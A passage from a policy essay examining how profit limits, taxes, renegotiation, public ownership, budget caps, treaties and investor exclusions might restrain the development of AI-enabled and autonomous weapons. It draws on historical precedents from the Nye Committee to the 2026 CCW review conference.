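|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3,000 | 333,000 |
| 10% | $2,750 | 364,000 |
| None | $2,500 | 400,000 |

With a fixed budget, the army can buy 20 percent more drones if the profit is abolished. A profit limit reduces the number of weapons only if it shrinks the budget, perhaps because companies lobby less, or if it drives away suppliers and investors that the army cannot replace.

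### The Nye Committee

In 1934 the US Senate set up a committee to investigate reports that arms makers had pushed the country into the First World War. Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, chaired it. The committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, but found little hard evidence of an active conspiracy, according to *Merchants of Death*, an account by the Senate's historians.

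The Nye Committee (1936) reported that almost every arms company it investigated had at times used what amounted to bribery to win foreign orders. It found no company that had supported a proposal to limit armaments, and several that had worked against such proposals. Boeing's agent in China sold ten aircraft to the government in Canton and told the company that the sale was "quite a stimulant" to business with the rival government in Nanking. While Congress was considering a $617 million naval bill, the president of an American shipyard asked a newspaper publisher to reprint a Japanese war-scare story whose source another paper had already discredited. The committee still concluded that its evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started wars.

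All seven members accepted this indictment, but they split four to three on the remedy. According to the Press Association's *Munition Makers*, the majority wanted the government to be able to build all its own warships, shells and armour plate, and to have enough factories to supply the Army with powder, rifles and machine guns. The minority preferred strict control of private companies. The majority's plan would have extended an existing practice, since the Army already made its own rifles and field artillery and the Navy built half its battleships.

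Congress did not nationalise the arms industry. The Senate cut off the committee's funding in early 1936, after Nye suggested that President Woodrow Wilson had withheld information from Congress before the war. Congress instead passed neutrality laws, which restricted whom arms makers could sell to but did not limit their profits.

Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) calls for a new inquiry. The best argument for one is that it could obtain the kind of evidence Nye did. His committee read what a company's salesmen wrote to each other, while lobbying reports show how much the company spent. A modern committee could ask for messages between a drone company and its investors about when testing had to end. The Democrats could try this with their new subpoena power.

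### Profit caps and excess-profits taxes

The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, passed before Nye's hearings began, limited naval shipbuilders to a 10 percent profit, and in 1939 Congress set a limit of 12 percent for Army aircraft, according to Aronowitz (1970), in *Report of the Committee on Claims Adjudications*, a study for a federal advisory body.

Because the cap was a percentage of the contract price, a shipbuilder could keep $10 million in profit on a $100 million contract and $20 million on a $200 million one. Once a company reached the cap, it could earn more only through higher prices or more orders. The cap therefore weakened its incentive to build ships cheaply and did not reduce its incentive to lobby for a bigger navy.

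During both world wars and the Korean War, the United States also taxed excess profits, roughly those above a company's peacetime earnings or a normal return on its capital. The rates in the Second World War were very high. *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010), a history of wartime profit control, gives the example of Lincoln Electric, a welding-equipment maker. The Navy told the company to give back $3.25 million of its 1942 profits, but this cost it only about $600,000, because it would have paid the other four fifths in taxes anyway.

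A tax like that could make weapons safer. The invented company described earlier, worth $20 billion, skips a $30 million round of tests because the tests are worth only $10 million to its owners. If the government takes 80 percent of any extra profit, skipping the tests leaves the owners just $6 million richer, so they would be better off running them. This assumes that the tax doesn't greatly reduce the company's value, which is plausible only if the tax is temporary. The tax also makes every other expense cheaper for the owners, including unnecessary ones. And it doesn't change the incentives of start-ups with no profits to tax, which may be under the most pressure to hurry.

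### What the Renegotiation Board recovered

Nobody knew in 1942 what it should cost to build thousands of bombers, so some companies made very large profits on prices that officials had agreed to in good faith. Congress then let the government revise prices afterwards, a process called renegotiation. Over the war, renegotiation cut covered companies' pretax profits from an average of 18.5 percent of sales to 10.8 percent.

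The Korean War led Congress to create a permanent-looking version, the Renegotiation Board, in 1951. Aronowitz describes how it worked by the late 1960s:

1. A company with more than $1 million a year in sales to the military and certain other agencies reported its costs and profits on that business as a whole.
2. The Board's staff cleared 80 to 90 percent of the reports without further investigation and sent the others to a regional office.
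3. An accountant checked the figures. A "renegotiator" then judged how much profit the company deserved, considering its efficiency, the risks it had taken, the capital it had invested and its contribution to defence.
4. The company could agree to a refund or argue its case at several further meetings. If it still refused, the Board issued an order, which the company could challenge in the Tax Court.

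By June 1974 the Board had made 4,572 findings of excessive profit, worth $1.233 billion, according to GAO's *Causes of Excessive Profits on Defense and Space Contracts* (1975), a study by Congress's auditors. The government gained less, because companies got credit for the tax they had already paid. In fiscal years 1970 to 1973 the Board found $167 million in excessive profits, which came to $87 million after the credits. Even before the credits, that was only about $42 million a year, while the military was buying tens of billions of dollars' worth of goods a year. The Board may also have saved money that nobody counted, if companies charged the government less because they expected to lose any excess profit.

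The Board mostly caught small companies making simple things such as uniforms and ammunition. A large contractor could offset a very profitable contract against a bad one, since the Board looked at a year's business as a whole. Its members also disagreed about how much profit was excessive. For the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, the majority found $5 million in excessive profits, while dissenting members found $31 million, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing.

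Defenders of renegotiation had good evidence that it was needed even when companies competed for contracts. GAO auditors examined seven military clothing contracts that had attracted an average of 12 valid bids each. The manufacturers still earned very high profits, because the Vietnam War had raised demand so much that every bidder could charge high prices. Something similar could happen when several armies want drones at once.

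Congress let the renegotiation law lapse in 1976, and the Board closed in 1979. This brought the old Vinson-Trammell profit caps back into force, which alarmed small suppliers that had never dealt with them. GAO's *Profit Limitation Legislation* (1981) called the caps "unworkable" but supported some limit when defence spending rises quickly. Congress repealed the caps that year. GAO's *H.R. 3020* (1985) opposed reviving renegotiation and recommended that companies report their profits regularly, so that officials could set better prices in advance.

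A new Renegotiation Board would have trouble recovering excess profits from makers of AI weapons. The old Board exempted standard commercial articles, and a similar exemption might cover many AI products. A start-up that spends more than it earns would have no profit to refund, even if its rising valuation made its investors rich. Anduril's valuation rose by $29 billion between May and October 2026, about 13 times its 2025 revenue, but the Board would not have counted that increase as profit.

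But valuations depend on the profits that investors expect later. If Congress credibly and permanently limited those profits, investors would pay less for arms start-ups and fund fewer of them. This is the most plausible way for a profit limit to slow the development of AI weapons, but it would work only if the government did not replace the lost investment with its own money.

### Cost disclosure and commercial AI

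The Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962 is meant to prevent excessive profits when a contract's price is negotiated. A company negotiating a large contract without competition has to give officials its cost data and certify that the data are accurate, complete and current. If the data turn out to be wrong, the government can reduce the price. In GAO's 1975 study, one ammunition maker had supplied inaccurate data for three of seven contracts, and the government claimed back $3.9 million.

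The law does not limit profit. A company can ask for a 40 percent profit as long as it is honest about its costs, and officials then have to bargain. Officials also get no certified cost data when several companies compete for the contract or when the product is commercial.

American law defines "commercial" broadly. A product can qualify if it is of a type that businesses or the public use and the company has at least offered it to them, and small changes for the military don't disqualify it. The Pentagon may also treat what it buys from companies new to defence work as commercial. A general-purpose AI model that banks and hospitals already use therefore easily fits the exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Contract Pricing* explains that prices still have to be "fair and reasonable" and officials may ask for pricing data, but that they mostly judge a commercial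 product's price against what other customers pay.

The exception is sensible because a company with millions of civilian customers might refuse to sell to the Pentagon if it needed a special accounting system to do so. Officials also could not learn much about a fair price from the company's costs. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and costs $10 million a year to run for the Pentagon. A fair price might be $12 million or $200 million, depending on how much of the training the Pentagon should pay for.

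The exception is harder to defend for targeting software that a company built from commercial parts but no civilian would want, because there is no other customer's price to compare. Cost records for such a product would also show how much the company had spent on testing it, which might matter more to the public than a lower price. Congress could require companies to disclose their testing spending even if they keep their other costs private.

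### The 2026 fight over share buybacks

When a company buys back its own shares, it gives spare cash to its investors and usually raises the value of the remaining shares. Critics in both parties complain that arms companies buy back shares while their deliveries run late. On January 7, 2026, President Trump ordered underperforming contractors to stop buying back shares or paying dividends "at the expense of accelerated procurement and increased production capacity".

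Section 815 of the Senate's version of the 2027 NDAA goes much further. It would require every company that signs a Pentagon procurement contract of any size on or after June 15, 2027 to promise not to buy back listed shares or pay dividends, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Senate NDAA Would Impose Sweeping New Restrictions on Stock Buybacks and Dividends* (2026). The defense secretary could waive the ban for a company with an approved plan to invest in factories, machine tools, research, training or stocks of critical materials. The provision came from a bill by Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and the Republicans Josh Hawley and Mike Lee.

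Both measures are meant to increase output. A company earns its waiver by expanding production, and Mayer Brown's summary lists no reward for more testing, although the company might count some tests as research. If the policy works, companies will build more weapons with money that would have gone to shareholders.

In July more than 40 trade associations asked the Senate to drop Section 815. The Business Roundtable's *Multi-Association NDAA Section 815 Letter* argues that it would hurt pensioners who live on dividends, put Washington in charge of decisions that belong to company boards, and drive away the technology companies the Pentagon wants to attract. It also says that companies generally buy back shares only after paying for their investments. The associations have an obvious interest, but their complaint that the ban is too broad is fair. Partnerships pay their owners through distributions,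 so the ban could stop an accounting firm with a small Pentagon contract from paying its partners.

Section 815 would have little effect on AI weapons start-ups like Anduril, which have no listed shares to buy back and seldom pay dividends. It would mainly constrain the prime contractors they compete with.

The restriction on buybacks would affect large technology companies most. Alphabet spent about $62 billion buying back its own shares in 2024. If its subsidiary Google signed an ordinary procurement contract worth $200 million, Alphabet would have to stop its buybacks or get a waiver. Without a waiver, it would surely give up the contract. A measure meant to increase production could therefore unintentionally push some AI companies out of military work. But the Pentagon would more likely grant the waivers, which would give the defense secretary a new way to pressure any supplier that objected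 to his terms.

The House passed its bill without such a provision. After the November elections, the associations asked negotiators to leave the provision out of the final law, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction*. Congress had not settled the matter by early December. Mayer Brown thinks a narrower version could well survive.

### Public ownership

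In August 1936 France's new left-wing government passed a law to nationalise arms factories, a step the Nye committee's majority had recommended for the United States. It also merged most of the aircraft makers into a few companies under state control. Nationalisation did not make France build fewer weapons. Production was poor in 1937, then rose steeply as Germany became more threatening and the government paid for new machines. Historians disagree about whether nationalisation caused the early delay or made the later growth possible.

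The American economist John Kenneth Galbraith revived the idea in 1969. He argued that the biggest arms companies were private in name only, since they sold almost everything to the government and often used its factories and money. GAO's study gives this some support, as 85 percent of the excess-profit cases against the larger contractors involved facilities or materials the government had supplied. Galbraith thought that openly public companies would at least have to stop lobbying and donating as if they were ordinary businesses.

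Compact's recent article *Nationalize the Defense Industry* proposes that the government buy 51 percent of each of the five largest contractors and let Congress appoint public representatives to their boards. The plan would not cover start-ups or frontier AI companies. As a shareholder, the government would also gain whenever the contractors exported more.

State-owned weapon makers have fought for orders as hard as private ones. In the Soviet Union, design bureaus competed to have their missiles chosen. Vladimir Chelomei, the head of one bureau, employed Nikita Khrushchev's son. At the end of the 1960s, Chelomei and a rival, Mikhail Yangel, fought so bitterly over the next generation of missiles that people in the industry called it the "little civil war". The leadership ended it by paying for both designs. Neither bureau had shareholders, but their chiefs wanted prestige and their workers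 wanted the next project. Much the same is true of China's state-owned arms groups today.

American arsenals had a similar problem with testing. The government's Springfield Armory had developed the Army's M14 rifle. In the early 1960s, Army testers compared it with the lighter AR-15, which a private company had offered. An Army inspector general later found that some of the testers had favoured the M14. Public ownership had given the designer and the testers a shared interest in the M14. The Pentagon closed the armory in 1968.

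For AI weapons, public ownership would still remove some dangers. A government laboratory would not depend on investors' money that could run out in 20 months, and it could not use trade secrets to keep independent testers away from a model. But it would need testers from outside the ministry that built the weapon, and it would have to hire engineers whom private companies pay far more. The build-up would also continue for as long as ministers and generals wanted it.

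### Government-owned AI infrastructure

The Trump administration has proposed a limited form of public ownership for AI. Its 2027 defence request included $46 billion for "government-owned artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure", nearly as much as it wanted for drones, MeriTalk reports. Like the drone money, this funding depended on a reconciliation bill, so it has very little chance of passing in that form. The administration gave little detail about what the money would buy, though the phrase suggests data centres and the chips inside them.

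The Pentagon would own the computers but still license its AI models from private companies, and most of the $46 billion would go to chip makers and builders. The arrangement might resemble the Army's ammunition plants, which the government owns and contractors run for a fee.

If the Pentagon owned its data centres, it could run several companies' models and replace one more easily. It could also train its own models, free of any supplier's restrictions. Both changes would reduce the companies' commercial power over the military, but also their ability to refuse uses they consider dangerous.

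The $46 billion of computers could make weapons safer if testers got a share of them. Checking software against 30,000 simulated scenes after every update takes a lot of computing power, which government testers now have to find somewhere. But the administration that requested the computers also halved its operational testing office, so Congress would probably have to reserve capacity for testing by law. Otherwise the computers would mainly let the armed forces use more AI sooner.

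### Converting factories to civilian work

Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, argued for decades that arms factories need a way to switch to civilian production. Workers and legislators defend a weapon partly because they can see nothing else for the plant to make. Melman wanted a committee of managers and workers at each large military plant to prepare civilian products before the orders stopped. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced similar bills from the 1970s on, but none passed.

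The best-known conversion plan came from shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, a British company that faced job cuts and did about half its business with the military. In 1976 they published a list of some 150 products that the workforce could make instead, including heat pumps, wind turbines, kidney machines and a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails. Management rejected the plan. Some of the ideas look good in hindsight, but the company never tried them, so nobody knows whether they would have kept the factories open.

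Melman himself explained why conversion often fails. Engineers who have spent their careers designing weapons learn to pursue performance at almost any cost, while a bus company needs cheap, reliable vehicles. In the 1970s, a Boeing helicopter division built streetcars for Boston and San Francisco. The streetcars broke down so often that Boston sent some back.

AI companies would find conversion easier, since most of their customers are already civilians. A frontier AI company that lost its Pentagon contracts would barely need to change its product. It could also return to military work within weeks, using the same model. A drone factory is somewhere in between, because it could make crop sprayers or delivery drones, though perhaps far fewer than an army orders.

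Conversion makes weapons cuts easier to vote for once a government has decided on them, but it does not cut weapons by itself. Its value therefore depends on timing. Anduril's Arsenal-1 is new, and few communities depend on drone factories yet, so a conversion plan written now would face much less resistance than one written when 10,000 people work at Arsenal-1.

### Limits on the budget

Congress could refuse to give the Pentagon more money for AI. Weissman and Wooten (2024), in *A.I. Joe*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, recommend that the Pentagon pay for AI out of its existing budget. They reason that AI is supposed to save money and that the Pentagon already wastes a great deal. They accept that the military will use more AI and think it should, but they want the United States to renounce autonomous weapons.

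Their limit would make AI weapons compete for funding with older weapons, which have more support in Congress. When the Pentagon planned to pay for Replicator from existing funds, a Republican subcommittee chairman soon voiced concern that it would take money from other programmes.

However, a dollar limit only weakly restricts cheap weapons. The Army expects to pay roughly $2,900 for a small drone, so the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomy in fiscal 2026 would buy about 4.6 million of them. Software costs even less to copy, and a government could connect targeting for its whole arsenal to one program without spending anything extra on AI.

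Congress also tends to evade its own limits. It capped defence spending in 2011, then moved tens of billions of dollars of ordinary military expenses into a war fund that the caps did not cover. A cap on AI alone would be even easier to evade, because officials could describe a drone's software as navigation or maintenance.

A tight budget could make the remaining weapons more dangerous if the armed services cut testing because it doesn't add to the number of drones they can show Congress. Congress could prevent that by funding independent tests separately and forbidding the Pentagon to spend the money on anything else.

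## Treaties and investor exclusions that would shrink the market

A spending cap in one country leaves its companies free to sell abroad. An international ban closes foreign markets too, and it can deter investors, engineers and civilian customers. In 2016 an American company stopped making a weapon that a treaty had banned, although the United States had never joined the treaty. Whether a ban could have a similar effect on AI weapons depends on how many large buyers would accept it and whether anyone could check what a weapon's software does.

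### What a ban does to a company's sums

The figures in this example are invented. A company can spend $300 million now to develop a drone that finds and attacks people by itself. It expects sales to bring in $500 million after manufacturing costs, five years from now. Because investors want a return of 8 percent a year, the $500 million is worth about $340 million today, and the project gains about $40 million.

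| Situation | Value of the sales today | Gain or loss on the project |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | $340 million | +$40 million |
| Investors want 10 percent | $310 million | +$10 million |
| A fifth of the sales disappear | $272 million | −$28 million |
| Both | $248 million | −$52 million |

In this example, losing buyers reduces the company's profit more than paying investors a higher return does. If the drone also damages the company's reputation and drives away civilian customers who bring in $50 million of profit, it isn't worth building even if every army still wants it. A ban that also binds rivals removes a common reason for going ahead, that someone else would take the contract.

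All this assumes the company pays for development. If its own government pays the $300 million in advance, the company can make money from that one customer and ignore a ban abroad. A treaty without the United States would therefore put more pressure on start-ups, which spend investors' money and need exports, than on prime contractors whose development the government pays for.

### Cluster munitions and Textron's exit

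A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs over a wide area. Some bombs don't explode when they land, and kill people years later. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) stalled, Norway invited willing states to negotiate outside it, and 107 of them adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in May 2008. The new treaty bans production and sale as well as use. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not join.

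The American company Textron made a cluster bomb called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. It was close to an autonomous weapon, because each of its 40 small warheads used infrared and laser sensors to find a vehicle and then fired at it. In August 2016 Textron announced that it would stop making the bomb, citing falling orders and a political climate that made it hard to get U.S. government approval for foreign sales. Three months earlier, the Obama administration had suspended deliveries of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, which had used them in Yemen.

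Textron probably stopped making cluster munitions more because it lost buyers than because it lost investors. The Pentagon had not requested money for new ones since 2007, so the company depended on exports. Norway's state fund excluded Textron in 2009, but the company kept making the weapons for another seven years. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the outrage over Yemen, although the treaty had helped make the weapons notorious.

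The American government later returned to cluster munitions. It sent old cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, and The Intercept reported that in September 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy new ones for $210 million from Tomer. The Israeli state owns Tomer, so there are no private investors who could sell their shares in it.

AI weapons would be harder to force off the market than Textron's cluster bomb. The US government had stopped ordering that bomb, whereas the Pentagon wants far more drones. The cluster treaty's definition is also easier to check, because it depends partly on the number and weight of submunitions. It exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms and meets certain other conditions. Textron's bomb had too many, and they were too light. Inspectors couldn't use a similar count or weight to tell whether a drone waits for an operator.

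### Chemical weapons and an industry that wanted inspections

The chemical industry has both opposed and supported arms control. In the 1920s, American chemical companies helped lobby against the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. By the 1990s, the industry's main American trade association was urging the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans production and stockpiling. Companies had helped negotiators try out inspections and write rules to protect trade secrets.

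The companies' interests had changed. They earned almost nothing from chemical weapons and did not want the public to associate them with gas attacks. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association warned that American companies could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected it. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

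Under the convention, governments declare factories that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals, and international inspectors visit them, check records and take samples. By July 2023, member states had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The system can still miss violations. Syria joined in 2013, but international investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017.

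A treaty on AI weapons could copy the trade penalty, for example by restricting sales of advanced chips to countries that stay out. The industry's support would be harder to copy, since many AI companies now earn money from the armed forces. Inspections might also expose a company's trained models, which are among its most valuable secrets. The American drug industry feared for its own secrets and opposed strict inspections for biological weapons. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001, and the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspectors.

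### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. They also banned transfers of such weapons, so a manufacturer could not legally supply even a country outside the treaty. The US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that autumn. China's state-owned Norinco had been advertising a portable laser that could damage eyes, but China accepted the ban, and the United States eventually did too.

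The ban on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent, because the great powers accepted it before the lasers had spread, in the same forum that is now discussing autonomous weapons. But no army relied on blinding lasers, and armies could keep the lasers they needed for measuring distance and guiding bombs. Governments accepted the ban without inspections because they had little to gain by cheating. They have much more to gain from autonomous weapons, as the war in Ukraine has shown.

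The laser ban's test is still useful because it depends on what a weapon was designed to do. A company's brochures, training data and demonstrations could show that it designed a drone to hunt people, even if the drone has other uses.

### How could anyone verify a software limit?

Two drones with identical hardware can differ in whether they need an operator's approval to attack, because a software update can remove that requirement. An inspection in March would therefore not show whether a drone still needed approval in April. A government could also use a legal version of the software in peacetime and install an illegal one on the first day of a war.

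In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking attacks instead of weapons. Simplified, their method works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw and the order the operator gave.
2. The armed force computes a short code from the record and promptly deposits it with an international body. Anyone who later alters the record gets a different code. The record itself stays secret.
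3. After a suspicious attack, the body asks for that record and checks it against the code.

Suppose a country let its weapons choose targets without an operator in 5 percent of attacks and had no valid records for those attacks. Inspectors who asked for the records of 60 randomly chosen attacks would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation. If the share of such attacks were 0.5 percent, the chance would fall to 26 percent.

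This would work only if inspectors learned of the attacks from someone other than the attacker. The country could also have an operator press a button every two seconds without looking, and the records would all be valid. Armed forces would also object to handing over wartime footage, though they might show it to a few cleared inspectors.

Treaty members could monitor weapons sales more easily than they could monitor armies. A company that wants to export a drone that hunts people has to advertise that ability, demonstrate it and train the buyer's soldiers. A ban on such sales would push them into secrecy, where a start-up would struggle to win the large orders its investors expect. The ban would do little about weapons that a state-owned company builds only for its own country's army.

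### What the proposed treaty would ban

Most supporters want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants the ban to cover weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants much the same, and argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons will often not know whom or what they will strike, or when and where.

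Under such a treaty, a drone that searches a town for men with rifles would be illegal. One that searches an empty valley for tanks might be legal if its users limited where and how long it operated. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would probably stay legal. The ban would remove a product from the market, while the restrictions would add similar costs for every bidder.

Neither part would necessarily cover decision-support systems such as Maven, because a person approves each target.

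### What the large military powers want

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules on autonomous weapons, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The American position has hardened. *Large majority against killer robots* (2023) reports that the United States voted in a General Assembly committee in 2023 for the first UN resolution on these weapons. A year later it vigorously opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024).

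China abstained in that 2023 committee vote. It had said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn on their own in unexpected ways. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and give up very little.

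India was among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty in 2021, according to Nezavisne novine's *Diplomate u Ženevi bez dogovora o ograničenju robota ubica*, and it voted against the first General Assembly resolution two years later. Ukraine has more immediate reasons to want autonomous weapons than any of these countries. But it was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian.

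### The votes and the November 2026 conference

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, and it has passed one on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Human Rights Watch reports that the vote was 152 to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the next resolution in committee. These resolutions are not binding, and a government can vote for talks without committing to their result.

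The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Their expert group had spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. During its March 2026 session, the number of states ready to negotiate on that text rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation that follows the talks. In early September the group adopted a non-binding text by consensus. Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that states had substantially diluted it in the last hours.

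The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations (Texas Public Radio, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to a Stop Killer Robots headline. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. Early on November 21 the members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

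The expert group has two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding agreement was still open. It is, but Russia and the United States can block such an agreement in 2028 as easily as they could have in 2026.

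The possibility of a ban changes little for a company deciding what to build now. In the invented example, suppose the managers see a one in four chance of a ban that would cut their sales by a fifth. On average, they would lose 5 percent of sales, and the company would still gain $23 million from the drone.

Some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to negotiate outside the CCW, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Supporters of the cluster munitions ban did this successfully. But the same report lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Those three accounted for about 44 percent of the world's military spending in 2024, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A treaty without them would mainly affect exports.

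The UN is also separately discussing military AI in general, and that discussion could cover targeting software. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on the subject, and 118 to 9 for a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia opposed both, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Britain and France also voted against the nuclear resolution, though both have promised human control.

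### What PAX and Privacy International ask for

The first of those exchanges took place in Geneva on June 15–17, 2026, according to *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026). On the last day, Privacy International urged states to start work on a binding agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and strictly regulate others (*Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026).

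*When algorithms go to war*, which PAX and Privacy International published that month, goes well beyond the two-part treaty. It calls for states to start treaty negotiations without delay. It also calls for a moratorium on AI in the use of force, including decision-support systems, until there are international rules and effective safeguards.

Under one set of proposals, companies would stop developing or selling autonomous weapons that work without meaningful human control, and would commit publicly to that policy. They would also stop supplying AI for the use of force until rules for it exist. Investors would adopt policies on military AI and require each company they finance to guarantee that it does not contribute to either kind of product.

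The moratorium would cover the systems that planners used in Gaza and Iran. Read literally, it would also cover software that helps shoot down incoming missiles, and few governments under drone attack would give that software up. Exempting defences against uncrewed targets would make the moratorium easier to accept.

The request to companies faces the same problem that Google and Anthropic did. A company that stops alone loses the contract to a rival. The request to investors is meant to help, because a fund that owns shares in all the suppliers can make the same demand of each without the companies having to agree among themselves.

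### Investors since 2022

Investors have mostly been loosening their exclusions of arms makers. Many European funds that used to avoid these companies began to readmit them after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Swedish bank SEB reopened six funds to defence companies in April 2022, about a year after excluding such companies. In 2025 Allianz Global Investors relaxed its limits on military companies for some of its sustainable funds.

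The European Commission encouraged this shift. In June 2025 it said that the EU's rules on sustainable finance do not bar investment in defence, and it moved to narrow some exclusions from "controversial" weapons to "prohibited" ones. It listed four kinds, all banned by treaty: anti-personnel mines, cluster munitions, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Autonomous weapons are not on the list. If most EU countries joined a treaty against some autonomous weapons, campaigners would have a strong case for adding those weapons to the list. Many funds would have to drop the manufacturers if they were added.

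Norway's state fund, worth about $2 trillion, excludes Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems because of their work on nuclear weapons, though Norway's air force flies Lockheed's F-35. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament paused new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. The government feared that the existing rules could force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies over their services to Israel. Selling Textron would barely affect the fund, but Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet are among its biggest holdings, so an exclusion for military AI would cost it far more than earlier exclusions did.

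Economists also disagree about whether exclusion hurts a company. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in 2009 that alcohol, tobacco and gambling shares had returned about 3 percent a year more than comparable shares. This suggests such companies have to offer higher returns because some investors refuse to buy their shares. But Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated that ethical investors would need to hold more than 80 percent of investable wealth to change a company's cost of capital by more than one percentage point. If they are right, exclusion could not produce the rise from 8 to 10 percent in the table.

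Those studies cover listed shares, and the effect on start-ups may differ. Norway's fund buys almost no unlisted shares, so it has no stake in Anduril to sell. But the pension funds and universities that invest in venture funds could refuse to finance weapons that seek out and attack people. A young company has few possible backers, so losing several of them might hurt it more than a boycott hurts Lockheed.

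### Does restraint bind only the scrupulous?

Opponents of a treaty argue that it would disarm only the countries that keep their word. There is good recent evidence for this view. Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine. Lithuania left the cluster treaty in March 2025, and by February 2026 it had also left the treaty against anti-personnel mines, along with Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland. All five border Russia, and they concluded that they could not safely accept a limit that Russia rejected.

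Supporters can reply that a narrow ban would weaken its members less. A country could renounce uncontrollable weapons and still keep its missile defences and anti-tank drones. But the ban would still weaken them somewhat, since many of the targets at the front in Ukraine are soldiers on foot, and if drones needed an operator's approval to attack them, jamming might prevent the attack.

Another reply is that a ban can slow countries that never sign it. Russia's Lancet drone uses a Western-built Nvidia module, and treaty members could jointly restrict parts for banned weapons. But Russia has obtained such parts despite sanctions, and the same chips go into civilian products. Richardson's equations suggest that a rival that hasn't signed may also show restraint, but only if it is reacting to the other side's weapons.

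Negotiators could meet the objection by delaying a ban until the United States, China and Russia had all ratified it, so that no country would have to go first. The 1996 treaty against nuclear tests has a similar rule, which requires 44 named states to ratify it, and it has still not entered into force. Even so, only North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons in the quarter-century after 1998. Governments could rely on that restraint partly because seismic stations detect explosions from far away, but they have no comparable way to detect a change in a drone's software.
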